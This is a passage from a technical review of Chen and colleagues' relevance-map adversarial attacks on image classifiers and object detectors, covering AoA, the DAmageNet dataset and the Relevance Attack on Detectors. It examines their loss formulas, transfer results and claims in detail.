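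The logarithmic loss can also fall without any change in which pixels the classifier uses. If the correct class has a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.05, SGLRP's starting values, p(1 − p), are 0.09 and 0.0475, a ratio of 1.9. If the attack changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.45, the ratio drops to about 1, even if both classes still depend on the same pixels as before. Part of what looks like an attack on the relevance map may therefore be an indirect attack on the classifier's output.

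Only the distract loss avoids this problem, because it does not depend on the map's overall strength. This probably makes it the cleanest test of the hypothesis. It beat PGD by 4 points on average and by almost 9 on ResNet152, but did not beat it on DenseNet121. Moving the map therefore seems to help transfer, though much less than the headline result for AoA suggests.

The boundary loss is evidence against any simple version of the idea, because it attacks the same maps on the same surrogate but transfers worse than PGD to all six victims. Changing how the loss combines two maps can turn a 10-point gain into a 6-point deficit, so a shared map cannot be sufficient for good transfer.

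Chen repeated the comparison between AoA and the baselines with four other surrogates. AoA beat both baselines on every victim. The means below are over the seven victims for each surrogate, again in percent misclassified:

| Surrogate | PGD | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 32 | 40 |
| ResNet152 | 38 | 53 |
| ResNet50 | 44 | 57 |
| DenseNet121 | 45 | 56 |
| VGG19 | 72 | 80 |

The gain of 8 to 15 points is consistent, but the choice of surrogate matters more than the choice of loss. Plain PGD on VGG19 transferred far better than AoA on any other network. Chen noted that VGG19's maps are much clearer and suggested that this might be why. However, if all the classifiers shared essentially the same map, the choice of surrogate would probably matter less.

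AoA also improves transfer in a way that other methods do not. One of these methods, SI, computes the gradient on several copies of the image with the pixel values divided by powers of two. When attacks were transferred from ResNet50, SI raised PGD's mean from 44% to 58%, about as much as the map loss did. Using both gave 72%, so the two gains were nearly additive. A combination of momentum and random image transformations improved PGD by 7 points but did not improve AoA.

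A more direct test would measure how far each victim's map moved on each image and whether that victim misclassified the image. It would also compare AoA images with PGD images that the victim misclassified equally often. If the hypothesis is right, how far the map moved should predict failures better than the drop in the surrogate's score does.

### DAmageNet

Since VGG19 was the best surrogate and SI the best addition, Chen used them with AoA to alter all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The altered images form DAmageNet, a fixed dataset that anyone can use to test a classifier without computing an attack. The root mean square change averages 7.2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and Chen reports that people can still easily recognise the objects.

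All 13 undefended classifiers tested had error rates above 85% under the attack. VGG19 itself had an error rate of 99.99%, and the other 12 results measure how well the attack transfers from VGG19 to other models. VGG16, a close relative, reached 99.85%. NASNetLarge had the lowest rate, 86.3%, compared with 17.8% on the original images. These rates include images that a model would have misclassified without the attack. ResNet50's error rate, for instance, rose from 36.7% to 93.9%, so the attack accounts for about 57 points.

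Cleaning up the images before classification hardly helped. Chen tried four methods, among them JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and every undefended model still had an error rate above 83%. Adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images to the training data, worked somewhat better. Five Inception-type networks trained this way had error rates of 70.7% to 82.2% on the attacked images, compared with 20% to 24% on the originals.

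The exception was a ResNeXt-101 network that combined adversarial training with layers designed to remove noise from its features. It misclassified 32.2% of the original images and 35.4% of DAmageNet. The attack had little effect on it, although it has to recognise the same objects in the same pictures. Either its relevance maps differ from those of the other classifiers, or a network can rely on the same image regions as they do without being as vulnerable to the attack.

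*DAmageNet* (2019) presented an older collection of the same name, with 96,020 altered ImageNet images and an average change of about 3.8. Chen describes a set of the same size, called DAmageNet2, with an average change of 4.2. He computed the perturbations on VGG19, used InceptionV3 to decide when to stop each attack, and discarded every image that any of four other classifiers still recognised. The 99.9% error rates for those four models are therefore a result of the selection. The 50,000-image set was not filtered this way, so its error rates are the better measure of transfer.

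### Later classifiers on the same images

The classifiers in Chen's test all date from the 2010s, and all are convolutional networks, which build up their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and mix information between all of them, came into wide use soon afterwards. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, included DAmageNet among their tests of both kinds. Converted from accuracy to error, their results are:

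| Classifier | Error on ImageNet (%) | Error on DAmageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 23.9 | 94.1 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 28.0 | 71.0 |
| ViT-B/16 with a stronger training recipe | 20.1 | 54.8 |
| ViT-Huge, pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images | 13.1 | 35.6 |
| The same ViT-Huge with Mao and colleagues' training method | 13.0 | 29.6 |

The figure for ResNet50 almost exactly matches Chen's 93.9%, although the two versions of the network differ by nearly 13 points on clean images. The newer models were much less affected. General accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because the plain ViT-B/16 is less accurate than ResNet50 on ordinary photographs but made far fewer mistakes on DAmageNet.

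Training matters as well as architecture. The two versions of ViT-B/16 have the same design, but the one trained with better image variations and regularisation had an error 16 points lower. Mao and colleagues' own method trains on images that have been adversarially changed and then rebuilt from a fixed vocabulary of visual elements. It cut ResNet50's error from 94.1% to 85.6%, but cut the stronger ViT-B/16's by only half a point. Several other forms of adversarial training made just as little difference to that transformer.

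The transformers may have done well partly because they differ so much from VGG19, the convolutional network that Chen used to compute every perturbation in the set. A low error on DAmageNet shows that a classifier withstands those 50,000 images, but an attacker who used another vision transformer as the surrogate could well fool the transformers more often.

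## How the Relevance Attack on Detectors builds its perturbation

RAD has the same structure as projected gradient descent, but its loss is a relevance map, as in Chen's attack on classifiers. Chen describes an early version in his thesis under the name ATTACTION, and Chen and colleagues developed it into RAD. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, the attack runs as follows:

1. Resize the photograph so that its longer side measures 416 pixels, and pad it to a square.
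2. Run YOLOv3 on the image and pick the class scores of the 20 most confident boxes. These output nodes are the targets, and together they form the set T.
3. Give each output node a starting relevance and pass it back through the network. The result is one relevance map for all 20 targets.
4. Compute the gradient of the map with respect to every pixel value. Do the same for several darkened copies of the image and average the gradients.
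5. Change every pixel value in the direction that weakens the map.
6. Pull back any value that has moved more than 16 from the original on the 0 to 255 scale, then return to step 2. Stop after ten rounds.

Steps 3 and 4 both work backward through the network. Step 3 divides the detector's scores among the pixels, while step 4 computes the gradient, which is how that division would change if a pixel became slightly lighter or darker. For instance, relevance might be highest along the rim of a stop sign, while the gradient is largest at a pixel just outside the sign.

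Chen and colleagues use automatic differentiation for step 4. An earlier version of the paper included a formula for the attack gradient, but it related the relevance in one layer to the relevance in the next and did not involve the pixel values. The latest version omits the formula.

### One map for many boxes

SGLRP explains one output at a time, so Chen and colleagues changed its starting values to cover several targets at once. They call the result Multi-Node SGLRP. With y(n) for the score of output node n and m for the number of targets, the starting relevance is

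- R(n) = y(n) · (1 − y(n)) if n is in T
- R(n) = −(1/m) · y(n) · Σ y(t) if n is not in T, where the sum covers all targets t

Take three scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first two as targets. The starting values are:

- first node: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- second node: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- third node: −½ × 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.2) = −0.045

From there, relevance travels down to the pixels by the same rules as in LRP.

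Adding two ordinary SGLRP maps would give a different result, because each map penalizes the other target. The map for the first node starts with 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07, and the map for the second with −0.14, 0.16 and −0.02. Their sum is 0.07, 0.02 and −0.09, so the two targets nearly cancel out. Chen points out that with m targets, adding the maps would suppress the relevant regions m − 1 times and highlight them only once. It would also take m times as long. Multi-Node SGLRP drops the penalties between targets and averages the penalties on all other nodes.

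Chen illustrates the joint map with a photograph of a room. SGLRP highlights the television, the chair or the bottle, depending on the target, while Multi-Node SGLRP highlights all three. The bottle is fainter than the television, which Chen takes as a sign of their relative importance to the detector. The formula does not support that reading very well because, as in ordinary SGLRP, the starting relevance shrinks as a score approaches 1, so a less certain object can easily be brighter. Several overlapping boxes on the television would also make it brighter.

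The formula also doesn't fully fit YOLOv3, which computes each class score separately. SGLRP's starting values are gradients of softmax, under which a higher raw score for "cat" lowers the probability of "dog". In YOLOv3, a box can have 0.7 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat", and raising one doesn't change the other. For a detector like this, y(1 − y) is still the correct gradient for the target class, but the gradient for every other class is zero. The negative values that Multi-Node SGLRP gives the other classes are therefore a penalty based on an analogy with softmax, not on the detector's own gradients.

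The penalty may still be useful because it removes regions that support both "dog" and "cat", but nothing keeps it in proportion to the evidence for the target. With "dog" as the only target, the starting values would be 0.21 for "dog" and −0.7 × 0.6 = −0.42 for "cat", so there would be twice as much evidence against the target as for it. Softmax would have made the two values equal in size.

Detectors that apply softmax within each box, such as Mask R-CNN, have a milder version of the same problem, because scores in different boxes do not compete. Taken literally, the formula penalises every output node outside T, including the "car" score of a box across the photograph. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they limited the penalty to the boxes they attacked.

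### Turning the map into a loss

Gradient descent needs a loss that is a single number, and a relevance map has a value for every pixel. In his attack on classifiers, Chen added up the absolute values of the map. For RAD, Chen and colleagues simply set the loss equal to the map:

L_RAD(x) = h(x, T)

"Relevance Attack on Detectors" calls the relevance map "normalized" but includes no normalisation step in its equations, and it does not explain how it reduces the map to one number. The paper presents RAD as an attack on the relevance map instead of the predictions, but whether that description is right depends on the missing step.

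If the attack summed all the values in the map, the result would depend only on the three scores, because LRP conserves relevance and the sum at the pixels equals the sum at the output. In the example, that sum is 0.21 + 0.16 − 0.045 = 0.325. The attacker could compute it without drawing a map, and its gradient would be that of an ordinary loss on the predictions. With a single target and softmax, the sum would always be zero, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. The attack could still have used a plain sum by accident, because the surrogates ran in TensorFlow, whose gradient function differentiates the sum of the values when given a whole array.

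The loss depends more on the map when it adds up absolute values. The propagation rules split relevance in non-negative proportions, so positive starting values stay positive as they propagate down, negative ones stay negative, and the two cancel where they meet. In the example, the absolute values at the pixels add up to 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.045 = 0.415 if nothing cancels, and to 0.325 if all the negative relevance cancels. The scores therefore confine the loss to a narrow range, and the arrangement of the map determines only where it falls within that range.

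The range can be wider on a real detector, because thousands of low scores outside T may add up. Twenty targets with scores of 0.8 start with 3.2 in total. If the other scores sum to 2, the penalty is −0.8 × 2 = −1.6, and the absolute total can be between 1.6 and 4.8.

| How the map becomes one number | What the loss depends on |
|---|---|
| Sum of all values | output scores only |
| Sum of absolute values, or of positive values only | output scores, and how much positive and negative relevance cancel |
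| Sum after dividing by the highest value | output scores, and how high the map's peak is |

Because the map is divided by its highest value, minimizing this loss would favor maps concentrated on one spot. A map with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a map with the values 7, 1, 1 and 1 both add up to 10, but after the division the first adds up to 2.5 and the second to about 1.4. This is odd, because Chen and colleagues describe attacked maps as having lost their focus.

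A more serious problem with the raw totals is that they can fall when the detector becomes more certain. If the three scores change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the plain sum falls from 0.325 to about 0.11, and the absolute total is at most 0.16. If the scores instead change to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, as an attacker would want, both totals are at least 0.345. This happens because y(1 − y) peaks at a score of 0.5. To remove a box with a score of 0.9, the attacker would first have to raise its starting relevance from 0.09 to 0.25.

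Yet the attack works on its surrogate. It reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 33.4 to 1.2 even without averaging over darkened copies, and Chen and colleagues show an example in which every box disappears. Either the loss they used differs from a raw total of the printed starting values, or the steps are large enough to carry the scores past the peak. The first seems more likely, but a remark in the thesis is evidence against it. Chen reports that the map was too faint to give a gradient in fewer than 5% of rounds. A map rescaled to a fixed maximum would not normally fade like this, so the map's raw strength seems to have mattered somewhere in the calculation. In those rounds Chen switched to the loss of Xie and colleagues, which is based on class scores, so the early version was then attacking predictions directly.

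Chen and colleagues link to a public code repository for reproducing their results, and the line that reduces the map to a number would answer the question. An experiment could also answer it by replacing the map in the loss with the sum of the starting values, changing nothing else, and comparing how well the perturbations transfer to other detectors. If the scores on those detectors hardly changed, the propagation through the network would be adding little or nothing. Until one of these checks is done, the measured damage stands as a result about RAD's perturbations, but the claim that RAD attacks something other than predictions is unproven.

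### Class scores, positions and sizes

The attacker also has to decide which outputs of a box to explain and suppress. Suppressing the class scores should make objects disappear or change their labels, while suppressing the position or size should shift or shrink the boxes. Chen and colleagues tried all three on YOLOv3 and measured the mAP of YOLOv3 and eight other detectors on the 5,000 validation images of COCO. The last column of the table gives the mean mAP of the eight other detectors.

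| Nodes attacked | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | Mean of eight victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| Box size | 14.7 | 31.9 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Box position | 6.4 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 32.0 |
| Class | 1.2 | 19.9 | 20.5 | 25.0 |

Attacking class nodes worked best on every detector. Attacking size nodes worked so badly that the perturbation may not have transferred at all. As a control, Chen's thesis resized the images and added random noise with a standard deviation of 9. All seven detectors in the control scored slightly lower on these images than under the attack on size nodes. RetinaNet, for example, scored 31.2. Most of the apparent damage from attacking size nodes therefore probably comes from shrinking the photographs.

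Chen and colleagues suggest that class nodes transfer better because most detectors contain a feature extractor that was first trained as a classifier. This is plausible, but the test may also have favoured class nodes. The starting value y(1 − y) makes sense for a number between 0 and 1. YOLOv3's class scores and the offsets that place a box's centre within its grid cell are such numbers, but the box's width and height are not, since YOLOv3 computes them by scaling a preset box. The order in which the three kinds of node transfer therefore roughly matches how well the formula suits them. Tsunakawa and colleagues had used a separate rule for box coordinates, but Chen and colleagues do not describe one.

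Results from attacks on predictions also do not establish whether class nodes are the better choice. In his thesis, Chen writes that losses based on class transfer better than losses based on the box, but his own figures show the opposite for the two attacks he cites. An attack on class scores left RetinaNet at 29.2, and an attack that shrank the boxes left it at 25.8. The box attack did more damage to all seven victim detectors. In the later paper, Chen and colleagues write that experience with attacking predictions does not apply to attacking relevance, and they base their choice of class nodes on their test with maps.

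### The number of boxes

The number of target boxes hardly matters. With 10, 20 or 30 boxes, RetinaNet scored 19.9, 19.9 and 20.1, and no detector's score varied by more than 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues also tried attacking every box whose raw score was above −1, −2 or −3, thresholds that correspond to confidences of about 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05 in YOLOv3. The largest difference was half a point.

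They conclude that an attacker doesn't need to tune this setting. One likely reason is that RAD chooses its targets again in every round. Once the confidence scores of the first ten boxes fall, other boxes replace them in the top ten, so an attack on 10 boxes could reach up to 100 different boxes in ten rounds. Neighbouring boxes also share most of their features, so a perturbation that weakens one will often weaken those around it.

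Chen chose 20 boxes as a compromise, because more boxes take more graphics memory and fewer may narrow the attack too much. With one box, the formula reduces to ordinary SGLRP, which Chen expected to be ineffective on detectors because they output many boxes. The comparison of box numbers starts at ten, so it does not show how much the joint map improves on a single-box map.

### Averaging over darkened copies

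A perturbation that exploits peculiarities of the surrogate is unlikely to transfer. Researchers working on classifiers had found that it helps to compute the gradient on several variants of the image and average the results, and Chen and colleagues tried three such techniques in RAD:

- Diverse Input shrinks the image to 0.9 times its size and pads it with white at random, four times over.
- Translation-Invariant smooths the gradient with a 15 by 15 kernel, which approximates averaging over shifted copies of the image.
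- Scale-Invariant, the SI of Chen's classifier attack, turns a pixel value of 200 into 100, then 50, then 25.

Of these techniques, only Scale-Invariant made the attack much stronger. Without any of them, the mean mAP of the eight victims was 25.0. Diverse Input lowered it to 24.8, and Scale-Invariant lowered it to 21.1, with gains on every victim. Translation-Invariant raised it to 25.7, weakening the attack, and helped only against SSD512, which had the lowest mAP of the nine detectors before any attack. RAD therefore uses Scale-Invariant's darkened copies of the image. A detector can often still recognise a bus in a much darker photograph, so a perturbation that weakens the relevance map at several levels of brightness probably depends less on how the surrogate responds to one exact image.

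The paper is slightly inconsistent about the number of copies. Chen and colleagues describe four gradients, but their formula sums the k + 1 terms from 0 to k and divides by k. The wrong divisor would not affect the attack, because the update rescales the gradient. More copies do require more computation, since each needs its own run of the surrogate, relevance map and gradient.

The technique may also have a different effect on the other surrogates. YOLOv3 takes pixel values between 0 and 1, so halving them darkens the image. For RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, Chen and colleagues first subtract the average colour of the training images from each image. Halving the values after that step would pull every pixel toward the average, which lowers contrast without necessarily darkening the image.

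### How far each pixel moves

With g for the averaged gradient, N for the number of values in the image (height times width times three colour channels), α for the step size and k for the round, the update is

x(k+1) = clip( x(k) − α · g / (‖g‖₁/N) )

The expression ‖g‖₁/N is the mean absolute size of the gradient. Each value therefore moves in proportion to its own gradient, and the average movement per round is α before clipping. Chen and colleagues set α to 2.

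Suppose the mean gradient is 0.003 and the red value of one pixel is 120 with a gradient of 0.006. This gradient is twice the mean, so the value falls by 2 × 2 = 4, to 116. If the gradient stays the same relative to the mean, the value falls to 112 in the second round, 108 in the third and 104 in the fourth. The total change is then 16, which is the bound, so the value stays at 104 for the remaining six rounds unless the gradient changes sign. A neighbouring value with a gradient of 0.0003 moves by 0.2 per round, or 2 in total. A value with ten times the mean gradient would move by 20 in the first round, and clipping would reduce this to 16.

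Standard projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient and would move all of these values by 2 per round. Chen and colleagues rejected the sign because they consider it unsuitable for producing small perturbations. Their rule makes most of the change in the pixels with the largest gradients. In the final set of images they produced from YOLOv3, the root mean square change is about 6.5, well below the bound of 16.

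Because of the rescaling, it makes no difference whether the program sums or averages a map's values. Dividing a map by its highest value does have an effect, because that value changes with the pixels.

### Why the perturbation transfers

Chen and colleagues argue that the attack transfers because different detectors produce similar relevance maps. A perturbation that disrupts the surrogate's map would therefore also disrupt the other detectors' maps and cause their predictions to fail. They describe the map as "data-dependent and model-independent", at least among well-trained models.

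That description cannot hold for the attacked images. The perturbation changes no pixel value by more than 16, and a person still sees the same stop sign. Yet the map changes drastically, so it must depend heavily on how the network processes small differences between pixels, not only on the picture. Two detectors may well differ in that processing.

The map comparisons in the paper leave this point open. In one set, several detectors' maps look alike on clean images, but Chen and colleagues do not measure the similarity numerically or compare the maps with those of an untrained network. Another set shows surrogates' maps before and after an attack. For a photograph of a person on a skateboard, two surrogates have clear maps before the attack, then shapeless maps and wrong predictions after it. The attacker computed the perturbation on these same detectors, so the change in their maps shows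 only that the optimisation worked.

Chen and colleagues show the victim detectors' predictions but not their relevance maps. A perturbation computed on Mask R-CNN made five other detectors miss a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, and four of them reported a bed that was not there. This is good evidence that the perturbation transfers, and the shared hallucination suggests that it disturbs something the detectors have in common. It does not show that the victims' relevance maps changed first, or that this change caused the mistakes. Chen's earlier work on classifiers went slightly further by including the victims' maps after the attack.

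Chen and colleagues also observe that RAD's perturbations are more concentrated in distinct areas and more clearly structured than those from two attacks on class scores. They take this as a sign that RAD finds the most discriminating parts of the image. For one of the two, the attack by Xie and colleagues, they say explicitly that they replaced the original update with RAD's, so the difference in concentration must come from the loss. They did not test whether the concentration improves transfer, which they could have done by moving the same amount of change to other parts of the image.

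Two of the paper's results fit the explanation poorly. Attacks on the relevance maps of size nodes hardly transferred, so any shared property must be narrower than relevance in general, unless the formula failed on those maps. Transfer also depends strongly on its direction. A perturbation computed on YOLOv3 with the darkened copies cut Mask R-CNN's mAP from 42.1 to 20.4, a loss of 52%. In the other direction, YOLOv3's mAP fell from 33.4 to 24.2, a loss of 28%. The similarity between two detectors is the same in both directions, so something about the surrogate must matter as well.

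The remark about pre-trained feature extractors suggests a simpler explanation. If most detectors start from classifiers trained on similar photographs, they may share fragile features, and any attack that reaches those features through the class scores should transfer to some degree. The relevance map would then be one of several ways to reach them, possibly an especially good one. If this explanation is right, attacks should also transfer less well to detectors that process images differently. All nine detectors in the experiments are convolutional, and Yahn and colleagues later described RAD as an attack whose victim models have architectures similar to its surrogate's.

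## What the Relevance Attack on Detectors did to nine detectors

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues ran the full attack, including the darkened copies, on COCO's 5,000 validation photographs. They computed every perturbation on YOLOv3 with a bound of 16, then tested YOLOv3 and eight victim detectors on the altered images.

SSD512, RetinaNet and EfficientDet are one-stage detectors like YOLOv3, but the other five victims belong to one family of two-stage detectors. Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an added part that outlines each object. Cascade R-CNN refines each box in several stages, Cascade Mask R-CNN adds outlines to that, and Hybrid Task Cascade connects the outlining and the refining more closely. These four may well have inherited any weakness in Faster R-CNN, so similar results from all five are weaker evidence than similar results from five unrelated detectors would be.

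### Scores on the altered images

The table gives the COCO mAP. DAG is Xie and colleagues' attack on class scores, which Chen and colleagues also ran on YOLOv3. The column for shrunken images with noise is a control with no attack.

| Detector | Unaltered | Shrunken, with noise | DAG | RAD | Loss under RAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 33.4 | 31.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 98 |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 14.6 | 50 |
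| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 | 57 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 17.0 | 58 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 20.4 | 52 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 19.1 | 55 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 22.3 | 51 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 23.8 | 49 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 35.0 | 35 |
| Mean of the eight victims | 42.4 | 35.2 | 27.5 | 21.1 | 50 |

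RAD more than halved the mAP of six of the eight victim detectors, although Chen and colleagues write that it did so for all eight. The exceptions were Hybrid Task Cascade, which lost 49%, and EfficientDet, which lost 35%. SSD512 lost just over half, at 50.2%. At the looser IoU threshold of 0.50, only RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN lost more than half.

EfficientDet scored higher under attack than YOLOv3 does on unaltered photographs. It was the most accurate of the nine detectors, and its backbone, EfficientNet, belongs to a different family from those the others typically use. Either could explain why its score fell least. Accuracy alone doesn't predict the size of the drop very well, since SSD512, the least accurate detector attacked, lost a smaller share of its score than five of the more accurate detectors.

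The damage also depends on the size of the bound. When Chen and colleagues varied it, the attacked models' scores fell most steeply between 8 and 12, so RAD would have done considerably less damage at the bound of 8 that Jayasundara and colleagues use.

### The effect of shrinking the photographs

Part of the loss comes from shrinking the photographs to YOLOv3's input size, not from the perturbation. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels becomes 416 by 312 and keeps only 42% of its pixels. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide ends up 13 pixels wide, and a detector can easily miss someone that small.

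The control measures this side effect. Faster R-CNN dropped from 40.7 to 31.6 on the control images, so the side effect accounts for 9.1 of the 23.7 points it lost under RAD. Over all eight victims, the side effect accounts for about a third of the average loss.

Compared with their scores on the control instead of the unaltered photographs, the victim detectors lost between 28% (EfficientDet) and 48% (RetinaNet) of their mAP. This is a fairer measure of the perturbation's effect, which is still large for changes that people hardly notice.

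The control may overstate the side effect somewhat, because its noise (standard deviation 9) was stronger than RAD's perturbation (root mean square change of about 6.5). But the noise probably did little of the damage. Xie and colleagues found that their own perturbation became almost harmless when shuffled. SSD512 and YOLOv3, which normally work on small images, also lost the fewest points in the control, as expected if shrinking was the main cause. Shuffling each RAD perturbation and adding it to the same shrunken photograph would have been a better control.

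### The lead over earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues compared RAD with three attacks on YOLOv3's outputs. Besides DAG, they used Dfool, which lowers the confidence of the boxes YOLOv3 reported on the original image, and a localisation attack, which shrinks the width and height of those boxes.

The remaining baselines use InceptionV3, an image classifier, rather than a detector. Several are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The cross-domain attack instead trains a network on paintings or comics to generate a perturbation for any picture.

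| Attack | Surrogate | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mean of the eight victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | InceptionV3 | 30.4 | 35.4 | 38.6 |
| PGD with darkened copies | InceptionV3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 40.2 |
| PGD with momentum and a smoothed gradient | InceptionV3 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 30.3 |
| Cross-domain, trained on paintings | InceptionV3 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| Dfool | YOLOv3 | 2.5 | 29.8 | 33.8 |
| Localisation | YOLOv3 | 0.2 | 26.6 | 30.6 |
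| DAG | YOLOv3 | 0.6 | 23.4 | 27.5 |
| RAD without darkened copies | YOLOv3 | 1.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 |
| RAD | YOLOv3 | 0.7 | 17.0 | 21.1 |

An attack's success on the surrogate, YOLOv3, hardly predicts how well it transfers to the victim detectors. The localisation attack did the most damage to YOLOv3, but it damaged every victim less than DAG did. Dfool reduced YOLOv3's score to 2.5 but left the victims only 1.4 points below the control on average.

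RAD did more damage than every baseline on all eight victims. Chen and colleagues report a relative advantage of "above 20%". For example, RAD reduced Faster R-CNN to 17.0 and DAG reduced it to 23.4, a difference of 6.4 points, or 27%. RAD's lead over DAG ranges from 5.6 to 7.2 points across the victims and exceeds 20% on all except EfficientDet. Its lead over the best earlier attack on each victim exceeds 20% on five of the eight.

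The relevance map may not explain RAD's whole lead over DAG, because RAD also averaged its gradient over darkened copies of the image. Chen and colleagues gave DAG the same update rule as RAD, since DAG's original rule produced perturbations too small for a fair comparison, but they do not mention the darkened copies when describing DAG's settings. If DAG ran without them, it should be compared with RAD without them, which left Faster R-CNN at 20.5. The map-based loss would then account for 2.9 points of the 6.4-point lead and the averaging for 3.5. On EfficientDet, the map-based loss would account for only 0.7 of 5.6 points.

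If DAG did use the darkened copies, the full 6.4 points are due to the loss. Running DAG with and without the copies would settle this. The result is hard to guess because the copies do not always help. They made PGD on InceptionV3 transfer slightly worse to the detectors, although in Chen's earlier tests they had greatly improved transfer between classifiers.

Attacking a relevance map has an advantage over attacking the outputs directly only for class scores. For box sizes, the localisation attack, which works on the outputs, left the victims at an average of 30.6, while RAD's attack on the relevance map left them at 36.0. RAD's attack was also much weaker on YOLOv3 itself (14.7, compared with 0.2). For class scores, RAD without darkened copies left the victims at an average of 25.0, compared with 27.5 for DAG.

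The cross-domain attack's result is the hardest to reconcile with RAD's explanation of transfer. The attack uses neither a detector nor a relevance map, yet it did slightly more damage than DAG on average. This fits the simpler explanation that detectors and classifiers share fragile features.

The cross-domain attack may also have been at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues resized its perturbations to fit the photographs, which suggests that they left the photographs at full size. The PGD results also suggest this, since PGD's victims scored higher than they did in the control. If so, shrinking the photographs helped RAD but not the cross-domain attack. RAD's average lead over the cross-domain attack is 5.5 points, less than the 7.2 points that the victims lost in the control. The two attacks could well look about equally strong if they were compared on photographs of the same size.

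### Missed, misnamed and shifted objects

Because mAP alone does not show whether a detector missed objects, misnamed them or misplaced their boxes, Chen and colleagues used three further measures:

- Class accuracy ignores where the boxes are. If a photograph contains six objects, the measure takes the six most confident boxes and compares their classes with the real ones. Suppose the real objects are two cats, three dogs and a person, and the detector reports three cats, two dogs and a car. Two cats and two dogs match, so the accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%.
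- Box overlap takes the same boxes and averages their IoU with the nearest real object of the same class. A box with the wrong class counts as zero.
- Average recall is the share of real objects found, averaged over several IoU thresholds.

The averages over the eight victims, in percent, are:

| Attack | Class accuracy | Box overlap | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dfool | 74.6 | 51.1 | 47.9 |
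| Localisation | 72.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| DAG | 67.2 | 45.3 | 40.3 |
| RAD | 62.1 | 39.5 | 34.2 |

RAD was the strongest attack on every measure and every victim. But Chen and colleagues do not give these figures for the unaltered photographs or the control, so readers can use the table to rank the attacks but not to tell how much damage each one did. Dfool can serve as a rough baseline because it barely transferred. RAD lowered class accuracy by 12 or 13 points more than Dfool did, and the other two measures by 12 to 14 points more.

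Box overlap falls when a box is displaced and also whenever its class is wrong. Dividing overlap by class accuracy gives a rough idea of how well the correctly named boxes fit. The result is 51.1 / 74.6, or about 0.68, for Dfool and 39.5 / 62.1, or about 0.64, for RAD. So the correctly named boxes fit only slightly worse under RAD, and most of the drop in overlap comes from boxes with the wrong class. The calculation is not exact, because the two measures treat surplus boxes differently. In the example above, the third cat counts as a miss for class accuracy but can still overlap a real cat.

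Average recall has a similar problem, because a low score doesn't prove that RAD hid the objects. At a strict threshold, an object counts as missed if the detector found it but placed the box badly. Recall also drops when the detector finds a pedestrian but calls it a dog.

Scores at single thresholds show more about displacement. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell by 53% at a threshold of 0.50 and by 62% at 0.75. Small shifts in the boxes would hardly have changed the score at 0.50, so most of the damage must come from missed objects, wrong labels, badly misplaced boxes and false detections. The published figures do not separate these, although the difference matters in practice. A car might still brake for a pedestrian its detector labelled as a dog, but not for one the detector missed.

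RAD left so few boxes on YOLOv3, its surrogate, that Chen and colleagues excluded that model from these comparisons as impossible to evaluate fairly. The victim models still detected many of the objects.

### Changing the surrogate

The comparison with earlier detector attacks used only YOLOv3 as the surrogate. Chen and colleagues also ran RAD with RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN as surrogates and reported the following detection scores. The last column averages the scores of the six detectors that were victims in all three cases.

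| Surrogate for RAD | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN | Hybrid Task Cascade | EfficientDet | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 14.6 | 17.0 | 23.8 | 35.0 | 22.0 |
| RetinaNet | 20.7 | 25.7 | 33.8 | 44.1 | 30.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | 20.4 | 26.5 | 34.9 | 45.4 | 31.5 |

In these results, the choice of surrogate matters more than the choice of attack. DAG on YOLOv3 lowered the same six victims' average to 28.4, doing more damage than RAD from either of the other surrogates. The victims averaged 36.0 in the control, which used shrinking and noise, so RAD from Mask R-CNN lowered the average by only about 4 points more than the control did.

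The order of the surrogates is surprising because perturbations usually transfer best between similar models. Mask R-CNN directly extends Faster R-CNN, but its perturbations damaged Faster R-CNN far less than YOLOv3's did. In the full results, RetinaNet's perturbations reduced YOLOv3 from 33.4 to 6.1 but left every other victim above 20. The 6.1 is either a misprint or by far the best transfer in the experiment.

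Later tests by another group suggest the opposite. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared four surrogates on 2,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, an older collection with 20 object categories. It tested five existing attacks and two versions of a new one, but not RAD. YOLOv3 was the weakest surrogate for six of the seven attacks.

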